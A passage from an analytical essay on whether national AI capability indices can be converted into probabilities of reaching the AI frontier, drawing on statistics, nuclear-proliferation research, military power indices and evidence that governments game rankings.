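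A score describes one year and contains no growth rate. A rate estimated from successive editions may be unreliable, because compilers often change the method between editions and single years can be erratic. Britain's score for AI venture capital in the Chinese index rose by almost 35 points in 2025, according to 刘, but it could not keep rising at that rate for long because the scale stops at 100.

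### Too few cases for calibration

It might still be possible to ignore these mechanisms and learn from past outcomes what probability a score of 22 corresponds to. Weather forecasters do something like this. They are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that it rains on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Anyone can check this because there are records for thousands of days.

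Very few states have reached the AI frontier, so a formula that converts index scores into odds is hard to test. Suppose such a formula gave 20 states a 5% chance each of reaching the frontier by 2030, and none did. Assuming the cases are independent, this would happen 36% of the time if the true odds were 5% (0.95 to the power of 20) and 82% of the time if they were 1%. The result would be unsurprising either way, so negotiators using the formula would still not know in 2030 whether 5% or 1% was the better estimate. With 100 such states, the figures would be 0.6% and 37%, which would be quite informative, but the world probably doesn't have 100 states with odds of even 1%.

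States' attempts to reach the frontier are not independent either. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, so a blockade or a new export rule could ruin many states' chances at once. If 20 states failed for that one reason, their failures would be closer to one observation than to 20. States that accept payment to hold back are also missing from the record.

Even a well-calibrated formula can fail to distinguish between countries. Two of the 36 countries in Stanford's index are at the frontier, if being several months behind still counts. A formula that gave every country a 2 in 36 chance (5.6%) would be perfectly calibrated on that list, but it would rate the United States and Luxembourg as equally likely to be at the frontier.

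### Fitting a curve to two successes

The standard statistical tool for turning a score into a probability is logistic regression. It fits an S-shaped curve,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (score − midpoint)))

where the midpoint is the score at which the probability is 50%, and the slope sets how sharply the curve rises around it. To fit one to Stanford's latest scores, count the United States and China as successes and everyone else as failures. China has 36.95 and India, the highest-scoring failure, has 21.59. Every success is thus above every failure, with a gap of 15 points between them and no country inside it.

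Any midpoint in that gap sorts all 36 countries correctly. The table shows four curves that do so.

| Midpoint | Slope | China (36.95) | India (21.59) | South Korea (17.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.27 | 0.3 | 91% | 9% | 2.6% |
| 29.27 | 1 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.0006% |
| 23 | 1 | almost 100% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 35 | 1 | 88% | 0.0002% | under 0.00001% |

The first two curves have their midpoint exactly halfway between China and India. Changing only the slope lowers India's odds from 9% to 0.05%, a factor of almost 200, and any payment proportional to the odds would fall by the same factor. Moving the midpoint has an even larger effect.

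The usual way to choose a curve is maximum likelihood, which finds the slope and midpoint that give the observed outcomes the highest probability. For the five countries whose scores Outlook Business lists, which also include Britain with 16.64, a curve with a slope of 0.3 gives the five outcomes together a probability of 79%, and one with a slope of 1 gives 99.9%. Steeper slopes keep raising the probability, so there is no best slope, and the curve approaches a vertical step. Statisticians call this complete separation. Software may stop at some large slope and report it as an estimate, but the number then depends mainly on when the program stopped.

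The step itself gives China 100% and India 0%, but these figures only reflect the known fact that China has frontier developers today and India doesn't. Forecasting future success would require scores from one year and outcomes from several years later, for enough countries that some moved from failure to success in between. The exercise is also partly circular, since Fattorini and colleagues include notable models among the indicators, so countries earn points for having already done what the curve is supposed to predict.

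The result is also very sensitive to what counts as the frontier. If China is judged by Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind in early December, it would miss a 90-day cutoff by three days. The United States would then be the only success, and the halfway midpoint would rise to 57.78. With the slope still at 0.3, China's probability would fall from 91% to 0.2% and India's from 9% to 0.002%.

### What no successes can rule out

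Even without the scores, we can estimate an upper limit on the odds from the fact that none of the other 34 countries in Stanford's index is at the frontier. If each had the same independent chance p of being there by now, the probability that none would be is (1 − p)^34. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 8.4%, so 8.4% is the 95% upper limit on p. That makes the 27% from the proportional method look very implausible as a typical figure, but it cannot distinguish 1% from 5%, since both are below the limit.

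The 34 countries also differ widely. They include Luxembourg and Estonia as well as South Korea, which according to Stanford HAI produced eight notable models in 2025, more than any country except the United States and China. An average over the group is therefore a poor estimate for its strongest members. If only ten of the 34 ever had a realistic chance, the limit for those ten is 26%, and if only five did, it is 45%.

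Adding countries with almost no AI industry has the opposite effect. The Oxford Insights index covers 195 countries, and 193 of them have no frontier developer if we count as before. Treating those 193 as alike lowers the limit to 1.5%. South Korea's odds would then seem to have fallen by more than four fifths because the index includes so many countries with little AI industry.

### Priors and penalties

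One good way to get a finite answer from data like these is Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and then updates it. For the 34 failures, a common prior treats every value of p between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and the updated average is 1/36, or 2.8%. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 100% and gives 1.4%. Although both priors are meant to express ignorance, the first estimate is about twice the second.

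A prior also keeps the slope of the logistic curve finite. Suppose the analyst fixes the midpoint at 29.27 and uses a bell curve centred on zero as the prior for the slope. The most probable slope given the five published scores then depends on the width of the bell curve. India's probability is about 9% with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 3% with 1, and about 0.06% with 10. Adding the 31 lower-scoring countries would make the logistic curve steeper and reduce these figures somewhat, but they would still be far apart.

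Penalised regression does the same thing. The analyst subtracts a penalty from the fit that grows with the slope, and a penalty on the square of the slope produces exactly the results above. Analysts normally choose the penalty size that best predicts cases left out of the fit. With two successes, this means leaving out China and testing whether a curve fitted with the United States as its only success predicts China's success.

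Priors are still useful. They make assumptions visible, so two governments can at least see what they disagree about, and they can contain real knowledge about chip supplies, budgets and stated plans. But the 9% or 0.06% estimate then comes almost entirely from the prior, so if the governments can agree on a prior for India's odds, they have nearly agreed on the odds already, and the index score adds very little.

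### Is a model from London British?

The United States and China are at the frontier under any reasonable rule on nationality, but Google DeepMind makes it harder to count the states that have reached it. The company is American-owned, has its headquarters in Britain, and has researchers in both countries.

Counts of AI models by country follow different rules. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution based there, so one model can count for several countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns models by the location of the authors' main organisation, but under its processing notes a model can also count more than once. Epoch AI, which supplies the data for both, records the countries associated with the developer and has a separate label, "Multinational", for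 organisations with ties to more than one country.

In Stanford HAI's count for 2025, Britain has one notable model and Google has 14, including any from DeepMind, so at most one of Google's models counted as British. That is a little surprising under the rule as written, since a large Google DeepMind model could easily have an author in London. The "Multinational" label may partly explain this.

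The facts can change as well as the rules. According to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Google has concentrated its AI leadership at its Californian headquarters. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who moved there in 2026, now runs its AI research and operations, while DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has become chairman and remains in London. The head of an important coding project also moved from Britain to California. Under a rule that assigns a developer to the country where its senior managers work, Britain may have lost a frontier developer that year through a company reorganisation, with no change in British policy and little change in any index.

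The most relevant question for pricing restraint is probably which country's promise would bind the developer. Britain could regulate what DeepMind does in London, but Google could respond by moving the work to California, as it has already begun to do for its own reasons. Britain would then lose jobs and tax revenue without reducing the number of frontier developers in the world. The United States has more power over the parent company. If both countries counted the same developer toward their odds, a buyer of restraint might pay twice for one laboratory.

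Cosine's planned model, by contrast, would be British under any of these rules, because a British company would train it on a British supercomputer for British customers. But it seems much less likely to be near the frontier. Many other countries have projects whose nationality is harder to decide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of the national AI projects in one survey have at least one foreign partner, and that four fifths of those partners are American.

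The choice of rule affects the statistics. If Britain counts as a success because of DeepMind, there is a success at 16.64 points and two failures above it, India at 21.59 and South Korea at 17.24. The separation between successes and failures then disappears, and maximum likelihood gives a finite slope, but only because of how a single company was classified.

### Ordering states and excluding some

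A score that cannbe converted into a probability may still rank states correctly by their odds of reaching the frontier, as long as higher scores go with higher odds by any amount. This very likely holds for large differences in score. The United States, for example, has better odds than South Korea, which has better odds than a country with no AI companies. The ranking could also be useful in a negotiation. If the parties could agree on odds of 5% for a state with 22 points and 1% for one with 12, they could place a state with 17 points between the two without a formula.

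The ranking is least reliable for states with similar scores, where it would be most useful. Stanford ranks India above South Korea, but South Korea's eight notable models and India's focus on deployment suggest that South Korea is more likely to train a leading model. The example of Norvia and Pellam shows that a state can score much higher than another and still be less likely to reach the frontier if it lacks one essential input. Ranking states by computing power and the other bottlenecks would therefore be safer than ranking them by total score.

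Capacity scores are probably most useful for ruling states out. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states starting with little or no capability cannot train frontier models, because doing so requires billions of dollars, an amount that rises every year, as well as gigawatt-scale power and a research workforce they do not have. A country with a $10 billion economy would have to spend 40% of a year's output on a $4 billion cluster, and would need a much larger one soon after. It is very probably safe to treat its odds of reaching the frontier by 2030 as zero.

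Woodward and Rogoyski go further and argue that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. They may be right, but this is a judgement about budgets, chips and know-how, and using it to exclude South Korea or the Emirates is riskier than excluding a very poor country. A low score is also a weaker reason to exclude a state when the compilers lacked much of the data, as Stanford did for Russia.

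## How well capability rankings have predicted outcomes

An AI ranking from a few years ago amounts to a forecast that anyone can now check. Tortoise Media published its 2023 Global AI Index in June 2023, and Stanford published its ranking for 2023 in 2024. The easiest outcome to count is the number of "notable" AI models from each country in 2025. Epoch AI picks these models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited. Stanford HAI, which publishes the totals, therefore warns that the list is not a census. It has published two sets of totals. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the first edition of a chapter in the annual report, uses Epoch AI's database as of February 12, 2026, and the revised report uses the database as of April 22.

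### The forecasts of 2023

The table shows both counts alongside the top tens for the two indices, which come from Campello and colleagues and Fattorini and colleagues. A dash means a country was outside the top ten.

| Place | Global AI Index, 2023 | Stanford, 2023 | Notable models in 2025, February count | Notable models in 2025, April count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 50 | 59 |
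| China | 2 | 2 | 30 | 35 |
| Singapore | 3 | 10 | not listed | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 5 | – | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Israel | 7 | – | not listed | not listed |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 9 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Finland | 10 | – | 0 | 0 |
| India | – | 4 | not listed | not listed |
| United Arab Emirates | – | 5 | not listed | not listed |
| France | – | 6 | 1 | 1 |
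| Japan | – | 9 | not listed | not listed |
| Hong Kong | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Stanford HAI's chart covers only selected places, so Israel, India, the United Arab Emirates and Japan may have produced a few models that it leaves out. The zeros for other European countries are more certain, because Stanford HAI gives Europe a total of two models, and Britain and France account for both.

The two indices put the United States and China first and second, and those countries produced far more models than any other. Below them, the Global AI Index did better than its instability under different weights would suggest. The four countries it ranked third to sixth all have at least one notable model in the April count, and the four it ranked seventh to tenth have none on record. A random ordering of those eight countries would put all four producers in the top four places one time in 70. Without Singapore's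 model, which is missing from the February count, the chance rises to one in 14. Stanford's ranking from third to tenth did not help predict which countries would produce models. The producers among those eight countries (Britain, France, South Korea and Singapore) have an average rank of 6.5, and so do the other four.

Neither index accurately predicted how many models each country would produce. South Korea produced eight, more than Singapore, Britain and Canada combined, yet the Global AI Index ranked all three above it.

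Stanford also published rankings for every year back to 2017, but the team chose the indicators and weights in 2024, when it already knew how most of those years had turned out, so these rankings are not real forecasts. China ranks ahead of the United States in 2017 and behind it from 2018 on.

The outcome data are also less reliable than they look. Between February and April, the number of notable models for 2025 rose by seven, from 95 to 102, but the combined count for the listed places rose by 18, from 89 to 107. One model can count for several countries, so seven new models could have added 18, but only if they averaged more than two countries each. It seems more likely that many of the additional counts came from models already in the database whose countries nobody had recorded. Stanford HAI counts 98 notable models for 2024, so the revision turned a decline in 2025 into an increase,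 although the revised text still describes a decline.

### What counts as a success

With so few cases, how well the indices predicted outcomes depends largely on how success is defined. If success means having a public model within several months of the leader, only the United States and China have succeeded, and both indices predicted every outcome correctly. This is weak evidence of their predictive value, since almost anyone following AI in 2023 would have named the same two countries. Requiring five notable models in a year instead adds South Korea, and requiring only one adds five more places.

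Counts of notable models also favor developers that release many models. Stanford HAI credits Anthropic, which makes the strongest public model, with 13 notable models between 2014 and 2025, and Carnegie Mellon University with 25. In 2025 South Korea's LG AI Research had four, as many as DeepSeek. South Korea's eight models are good evidence that it has capable developers, but they do not mean it is a quarter of the way to China's position.

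A 2023 prediction that China would match the United States by early 2025 could be judged right or wrong depending on how DeepSeek-R1 is measured. Stanford HAI describes the model as briefly matching the top American model in February 2025, but on Raschka's scale it was 130 days behind at its release a few weeks earlier.

France is the most awkward case for the Global AI Index, which left it out of the top ten in 2023. Mistral, a Paris company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. Mistral was founded only two months before the 2023 edition came out, but several of its founders had worked at the Paris laboratories of Google DeepMind and Meta, so the talent was already there. The index's first edition, from December 2019, did have France in its top ten. That top ten included seven of the eight places with a notable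 model in the April count, one more than the 2023 list. France was back in sixth place by the 2025 edition, after Mistral had become well known. A rise in rank that comes after a country has succeeded describes the outcome and can't be used to forecast it.

A parameter count measures a model's size and is weak evidence of how close the model is to the leader. France therefore counts as an error for the 2023 index if success means building large general-purpose models, but as a correct exclusion if success means reaching the AI frontier.

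### One figure against many

A composite index takes a lot of work to build, so it should predict better than any single indicator in it. To test this, we can rank countries for 2023 in several ways and count how many of the places with at least one notable model in 2025 appear in each top ten. The figures for private investment and past models come from Stanford's annual report for 2024. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the baseline because it isn't specific to AI.

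| Top ten for 2023 | Found in the April count (8 places) | Found in the February count (7 places) | Missed in the April count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index | 6 | 5 | France, Hong Kong |
| Stanford's index | 6 | 5 | Canada, Hong Kong |
| Private AI investment | 6 | 6 | Singapore, Hong Kong |
| Notable models | 6 | 5 | South Korea, Hong Kong |
| GDP | 5 | 5 | South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong |

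Ranking countries by private investment does as well as either index on the April count and slightly better on the February one. A list of the world's ten largest economies is only one place behind. These results give no evidence that an index built from dozens of indicators predicts better than a single indicator, though differences of one case mean nothing by themselves and a finer test might still favour the indices.

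The count of past models failed to predict South Korea's rise from outside the top ten in 2023 to third place two years later. Past output is a good guide to countries that already produce models, but it could not distinguish South Korea from the many other countries that had produced few or none.

Single indicators are much worse at predicting the size of the gap between countries than at predicting their order. Investment correctly ranked the United States ahead of China, but their best models were nearly level in early 2026. The 23-to-one investment ratio that Lynch reports for 2025 would therefore have been a very poor basis for estimating China's lag or its odds of reaching the frontier.

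Computing power should predict outcomes better, because developers can't train a large model without it. Of the computing power Epoch AI could trace in a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, about 75% was in the United States and 15% in China. That five-to-one ratio looks more plausible than 23 to one, although the study covered only 10–20% of the world's total and may well have missed a lot in China.

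Comparing individual sites produces a much larger gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, from November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Suppose that the leader's effective resources grow 9.9-fold a year, as in the rough formula for lags given earlier. A follower with a 7% share would then be

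ln(1 / 0.07) / ln(9.9) = 1.16 years

behind, or about 14 months. By the same formula, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days in early December corresponds to a share of about 56%.

Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers can combine several sites or rent computing power abroad, and they learn from what American laboratories publish. American companies also use much of their capacity to serve customers. A new data centre affects only the models later trained in it, so the comparison may be a better guide to 2027 than to 2026. Even within one country, the largest site does not guarantee the best model, since the strongest public model comes from Anthropic rather than SpaceX. Companies also rarely disclose how much computing power they use for a single training run.

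An estimate of a model's training compute that is inferred from its benchmark scores can't serve as independent evidence of how well the model would perform. Stanford HAI says that American models remain more computationally intensive than Chinese ones, but cautions that it can't fully substantiate this for recent years because American developers do not report their figures. Epoch AI estimates the missing figures from a model's hardware, or from its design and training data. Where neither is possible, it may use the model's benchmark scores.

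### Forty years of nuclear latency

Political scientists faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons long before anyone ranked countries on AI. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan defines the nuclear latency question as how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to. This separates capability from intention, much as estimates of a state's odds of reaching the AI frontier separate the chance of success from the chance of a serious attempt. Sagan considers the question very important and poorly understood.

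Early measures of nuclear latency resembled today's AI indices. In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), Stephen Meyer worked out what a basic weapons programme would need and looked for signs of those resources in national statistics, such as uranium deposits, electricity and nitric acid production, and industries that implied a supply of metallurgists, chemical engineers and explosives specialists. Meyer asked whether states build the bomb simply because they can, and concluded that they also need a motive.

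Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke turned this approach into a score in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007). They scored each country from 0 to 7, with one point for each of seven resources it had in a given year. This equally weighted composite index has the familiar problem of compensability, meaning that one resource can make up for the lack of another. A country with six of the seven scores 6 whether it lacks nitric acid, which it could easily buy, or nuclear engineers, who are harder to recruit.

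Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach took a narrower approach in *Almost nuclear* (2015), recording the dates and scale of every known plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel since 1939. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either is the hardest step for most states, so their dataset measures that step directly. A comparable AI measure would list the computing clusters large enough for a frontier training run and leave out patents and degree programmes.

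Just over 30 countries have had such a plant, and ten of them have built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. No state has built a bomb without such a plant, so the dataset is excellent for ruling states out. But only about a third of the states with a plant have gone on to build weapons. Even that figure may overstate the effect of capability, because several states built their plants in order to make a bomb.

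More capability can even make the outcome less likely. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller accepts that a civil nuclear programme gives a state useful technology, but argues that it also draws outside attention to any secret weapons work and gives the state more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors often depend on foreign fuel and equipment. Something similar could plausibly happen in AI to a country whose data centres run on American chips. Each shipment of chips would raise the country's score in a capacity index, but would also give Washington more influence over how the country uses them.

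### Testing the proliferation models

Statistical studies of proliferation consider motives and circumstances as well as capability, including rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested 31 variables from this literature in three ways, which Solingen and Malnight describe in a reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023). Extreme bounds analysis checks whether a variable's effect holds when it is estimated alongside many different combinations of the others. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and tests it on the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees and can detect a factor that matters only when another is present.

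Solingen and Malnight report that some variables fitted the cases used to build a model reasonably well, but that predictions of other cases were weak overall and no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The models did little better than an extremely simple one.

That baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. If 150 states existed over 60 years, there would be 9,000 country-years, and only ten of them would contain a state's first bomb. A forecaster who said "no" every time would be right 99.9% of the time. A model could match that record and still be useless for predicting which state would be next. Similarly, in AI, "No new country will reach the frontier this year" has been a very accurate forecast for some time, but it would assign no value to any hopeful state's restraint.

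Solingen and Malnight agree with most of Bell's criticism but disagree about the remedy. They think the studies left out politics. In their view, governments that gave up nuclear ambitions after 1970 usually did so as part of a turn towards the world economy, and the outcome depended on the strength of the coalition behind that turn. The statistical models used trade openness instead, which is easy to measure but can be badly misleading. For example, South Korea still traded very little in 1964, when President Park Chung-hee adopted an outward-looking strategy. Solingen and Malnight's explanation is uncertain because it rests on an in-depth comparison of a limited number of cases. But it shows how a variable can fail a test because it measures the idea behind it badly. The presence of a national AI strategy looks like a similarly weak measure of a government's determination to build frontier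 models.

Montgomery and Sagan (2009) identified a more basic problem in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*: the dates when nuclear programmes began and finished are ambiguous, and researchers seldom check whether their findings hold under different dates. India, for example, tested a device in 1974 that it called peaceful, and tested declared weapons only in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Only ten states have built them, so changing the date for one or two can change a result. The date a state reached the AI frontier is also ambiguous, as DeepSeek-R1 shows, and even fewer states have reached it.

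Old cases may also be a poor guide to new ones. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that most studies assume proliferation had the same causes in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology became easier to obtain, the strategic environment shifted and the non-proliferation regime came into being. To detect such changes, Kaplow trains models on a moving window of years and checks how well each version predicts other periods. This test is more realistic than ordinary cross-validation, which may train a model on data from 1990 to predict outcomes in 1960, because a negotiator in 2026 can only use data from earlier years.

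Some researchers are more hopeful about forecasting. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) observe that earlier studies aimed to explain why states sought the bomb, and they use statistical learning to build a model designed for prediction. A variable can predict an outcome well without causing it, and a real cause can be too rare or too hard to measure to improve a forecast. Prediction would be enough for setting a price on restraint, provided that nobody could change the variable just to raise the price.

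Agreements make the record even harder to interpret. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why comparing members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with non-members cannot settle whether the treaty works. Governments choose whether to join, and those with no interest in nuclear weapons join readily. Members would therefore have built fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. An AI agreement that paid for restraint would first attract states with no interest in building frontier AI, because they would give up nothing. If the parties later used the members' record to estimate the agreement's effect, they would probably credit it with stopping programmes that nobody had planned.

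### Military power and a score trained on outcomes

The standard measure of military power is a composite index much older than any of the AI rankings. David Singer and colleagues introduced the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in 1972. It averages a state's share of the world total on six indicators: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. Each has a weight of one sixth. To compare two states, researchers use the capability ratio:

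capability ratio of A = CINC of A / (CINC of A + CINC of B)

In 2012 China had a CINC score of about 0.22 and the United States about 0.14, so China's share of their combined score was 0.22 / 0.36, or 61%. Few military analysts would have called China the stronger of the two that year. China scored higher because of its large population and steel production.

Many studies have used the capability ratio as if it tracked a state's probability of winning, though nobody designed it as one. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, checked it against the results of well over a thousand militarised disputes between pairs of states since 1816. Each dispute ended in a win for either side or a stalemate, and stalemates were by far the most common. The ratio predicted these results barely better than guessing from how often each outcome occurs.

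Carroll and Kenkel then built a replacement from the same data. They trained several machine-learning methods on the six indicators for both sides, tested each on disputes left out of its training, and combined the methods according to how well they did. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations score gives a probability for each of the three results, and its improvement over guessing was about ten times that of the capability ratio. They also repeated 18 published studies that had used the ratio as a control variable. Substituting the new score usually made the models fit better, including on data not used to fit them.

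Since the raw data were the same, most of CINC's failure must have come from how it combined them. Its equal weights assume that a percentage point of the world's steel matters as much as a percentage point of its military spending, in 1850 and in 2000, whoever the opponent is. This is partly encouraging for the AI indices, because their indicators may contain more information about frontier odds than their totals do. The model also shows what a working conversion from capacity to odds would look like, since it produces probabilities that anyone can test against disputes not used to fit it. However, these probabilities apply only to disputes that have already begun. States that expect to lose often avoid disputes, so the score may be misleading about those that never happened.

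In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley criticised CINC and GDP for measuring gross resources, which ignore what a country must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. He argues that power depends on the net resources left over, and proposes GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a rough measure of them. By Angus Maddison's estimates, China's economy in 1870 was 1.9 times the size of Britain's, but Britain's output per head was six times China's. Beckley's measure therefore puts Britain ahead by about 3.2 to one, which fits what happened between them in the nineteenth century much better than GDP does. Across several long rivalries of this kind and a larger set of wars and disputes, Beckley found that the net measure tracked the results better than the gross ones.

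Beckley's measure is based on an argument about what uses up a country's resources, rather than on weights fitted to outcomes. WITSA calculates its alternative AI scores in nearly the same way, multiplying a per-head score by an absolute one and taking the square root, which does not change the order of countries. But the argument doesn't apply well to AI investment. The United States attracted 8.7 times as much private AI investment as China in 2023 and about 36 times as much per head, so multiplying the two would give it a score more than 300 times China's. Money that investors have committed to AI companies isn't needed to support the population, so it is already a net resource, and dividing it by population subtracts the cost of supporting people twice.

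### Why AI cannot yet copy this

An AI version of Carroll and Kenkel's score would have to be fitted to past outcomes. An old rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have about ten successes for every variable in the model. By that standard, a model using Stanford's 42 indicators would need about 420 countries that had reached the frontier, and one using its eight pillars would need about 80, but only two countries have reached it. Even the loosest definition of success in the backward test, at least one notable model in 2025, yields only eight places, which is too few for one variable.

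Treating every year as a separate case would add observations but little independent evidence. Stanford's series covers 36 countries for seven years, or 252 country-years, but the United States being ahead in 2022 and again in 2023 is hardly two independent successes. Solingen and Malnight object to proliferation studies on the same grounds, that multiplying observations does not make them independent in time or space. Counting companies would not help either, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have the United States' score, so their successes cannot show which differences between countries matter.

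A more promising option is to predict something gradual, such as how many months a country's best model is behind the leading one. Researchers could measure this every few months for each country with a serious developer, and a country that cut its lag from 20 months to ten would provide information even if it never reached the frontier. But the record would be short, and it would be least informative about states with low odds, because most countries have no model worth measuring.

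A longer record would run into the problem Kaplow raises, because the route to the frontier has already changed. Stanford and Tsinghua universities each produced 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, more than all but five companies. But in 2025, universities working alone produced only two of the 102 notable models, while industry produced 93. Weights fitted to the whole period would probably overrate countries with strong computer science departments and underrate those whose companies can pay for a very large computing cluster.

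## What happens to a ranking when money depends on it

An index may describe countries well only because nobody has much reason to distort it. Suppose 40 out of 100 countries have serious AI programmes. Thirty of those 40 have published a national AI strategy, and so have 10 of the other 60. A strategy is then fairly good evidence of a serious programme, because 75% of the countries with a strategy have one. If a treaty then pays countries partly for having a strategy, and all 100 publish one, that share falls to 40%, the same as for countries in general, and the indicator is useless. No country's capability has changed, and testing the index on past data would not have revealed the problem.

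A government can raise its score in three ways without becoming more capable. It can do things that count in the index but don't help anyone build AI, it can supply false figures, or it can pressure the publisher.

### Do governments respond to rankings?

Governments do respond to rankings, sometimes for the better. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report grading countries on their efforts against human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also once the department put them on its watch list. A country with the lowest grade can lose some American aid, yet even with money at stake, many governments responded with the kind of law the report was meant to encourage.

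*The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Rush Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, found that states changed their regulations in response to Doing Business, the World Bank's former ranking of how easy countries make it to run a company. Some also reorganised parts of their bureaucracy around it. Indian ministries worked for years to improve the country's rank, and politicians there believed that voters and investors were paying attention. The last edition alone recorded 294 regulatory reforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank's Doing Business Report* (2023). These reforms were not necessarily the right ones. In Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*, the economist Justin Sandefur says that the ranking drove policy conversations without necessarily reflecting what the Bank's own experts thought on each topic.

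These findings are encouraging for rankings that measure rules, because a government that changes a rule to gain points has still changed the rule. They are much less encouraging for using a ranking to price restraint. An AI strategy or a new law is at best a sign of the capability the parties want to measure, and a government that responded by getting better at building frontier AI would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

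Saudi Arabia is the best-documented case for AI rankings. Its *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) sets out a vision of the country as one of the world's leading data and AI economies. Sharma's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI* reported at the launch that the country aimed to be among the top 15 nations in AI by 2030. Saudipedia's *National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI)* adds targets of the top ten in the Open Data Index and the top 20 for data and AI publications. In that summary, only the open-data target is tied to a named index, so the government is free to pick an AI ranking that suits it.

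Saudi Arabia rose from 31st to 14th in the 2024 Global AI Index, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024). It came first for government strategy, but it had also been first the year before, so this can explain little of the rise. It ranked seventh in the commercial category and 60th for talent, according to EnterpriseAM's *Global AI index sees Saudi AI industry leading Arab world*. Heavy spending therefore seems a likelier explanation than strategy documents, although a change in method may also have helped. Tortoise expanded the index from 62 to 83 countries that year, and the United Arab Emirates jumped from 39th to ninth for development, which is faster than a country's abilities normally change.

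So Saudi Arabia shows that a government can make a rank an official goal, but not that it gamed one. Levy Yeyati goes further and argues that governments "invest for the index" instead of for their citizens' needs. Most of the examples are weaker than the Saudi one:

- The Emirates created AI ministries and recruited foreign talent, partly to rise in innovation rankings, according to Levy Yeyati. But they appointed their first minister for AI in October 2017, two years before the first Global AI Index.
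- The European Union scores well in indices that reward regulation, and this is supposed to have strengthened its ambition to regulate AI. The EU had been regulating technology heavily for a long time, so it might well have passed the AI Act anyway.
- Several Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English, with hardly any budget to carry them out. This would be the clearest case of gaming, but Levy Yeyati describes the evidence as anecdotal.

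Levy Yeyati also gives two counterexamples, Brazil and Chile, which put effort into ethical and rights-based AI frameworks that did little for their rank. Overall, the evidence suggests that governments notice AI rankings and like to do well in them. It doesn't show widespread gaming, but no large payment has ever depended on one of these scores.

### Which indicators are cheap to move

If a ranking determines payments, how much governments game it will depend on how easily they can raise each indicator. The table gives rough judgements of this.

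| Indicator | How to raise it | Cost and time | Effect on frontier odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts about AI | Have ministries and paid accounts post more | Very little, weeks | None |
| National AI strategy | Publish a document | Very little, months | Almost none |
| AI laws passed | Pass several short laws instead of one long one | Little, months | Almost none |
| AI patents | Subsidise applications | Moderate, one or two years | Small |
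| Listed supercomputers | Build one, or register an existing one | Hundreds of millions of dollars and years, or almost nothing | Some, or none |
| AI chips in one cluster | Buy chips and connect them to power | Billions of dollars, a year or more | Large |
| Leading AI models | Assemble a team and train one | Up to billions of dollars, years | Large |

Indicators that are cheap to improve can carry a lot of weight. Stanford's 2024 weights give a national AI strategy a larger share of the total score than all of a country's notable models. If payments followed the score, a government could earn a high return by publishing a strategy document.

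Governments seem to find less expensive reforms easier, even when no money depends on a ranking. The World Bank's *B-READY 2025 report* (2025) found that economies in every region and income group have more trouble providing public services for businesses than passing laws to regulate businesses. In AI, WITSA observes that countries legislate on cybersecurity and sovereignty faster than they build computing capacity, which leaves many with rules for infrastructure that does not exist yet.

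However, a rich state that wanted a higher score could pay to improve even some of the expensive indicators. WITSA counts computing power, along with strategies and training programmes, among the things a government can simply procure, and finds that countries are converging fastest on these kinds of capabilities. Company formation is harder to raise because no ministry can buy it directly. WITSA measures convergence across 105 economies and mostly relative to their size, so the finding does not mean that clusters large enough for a frontier model are spreading.

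### False figures and missing ones

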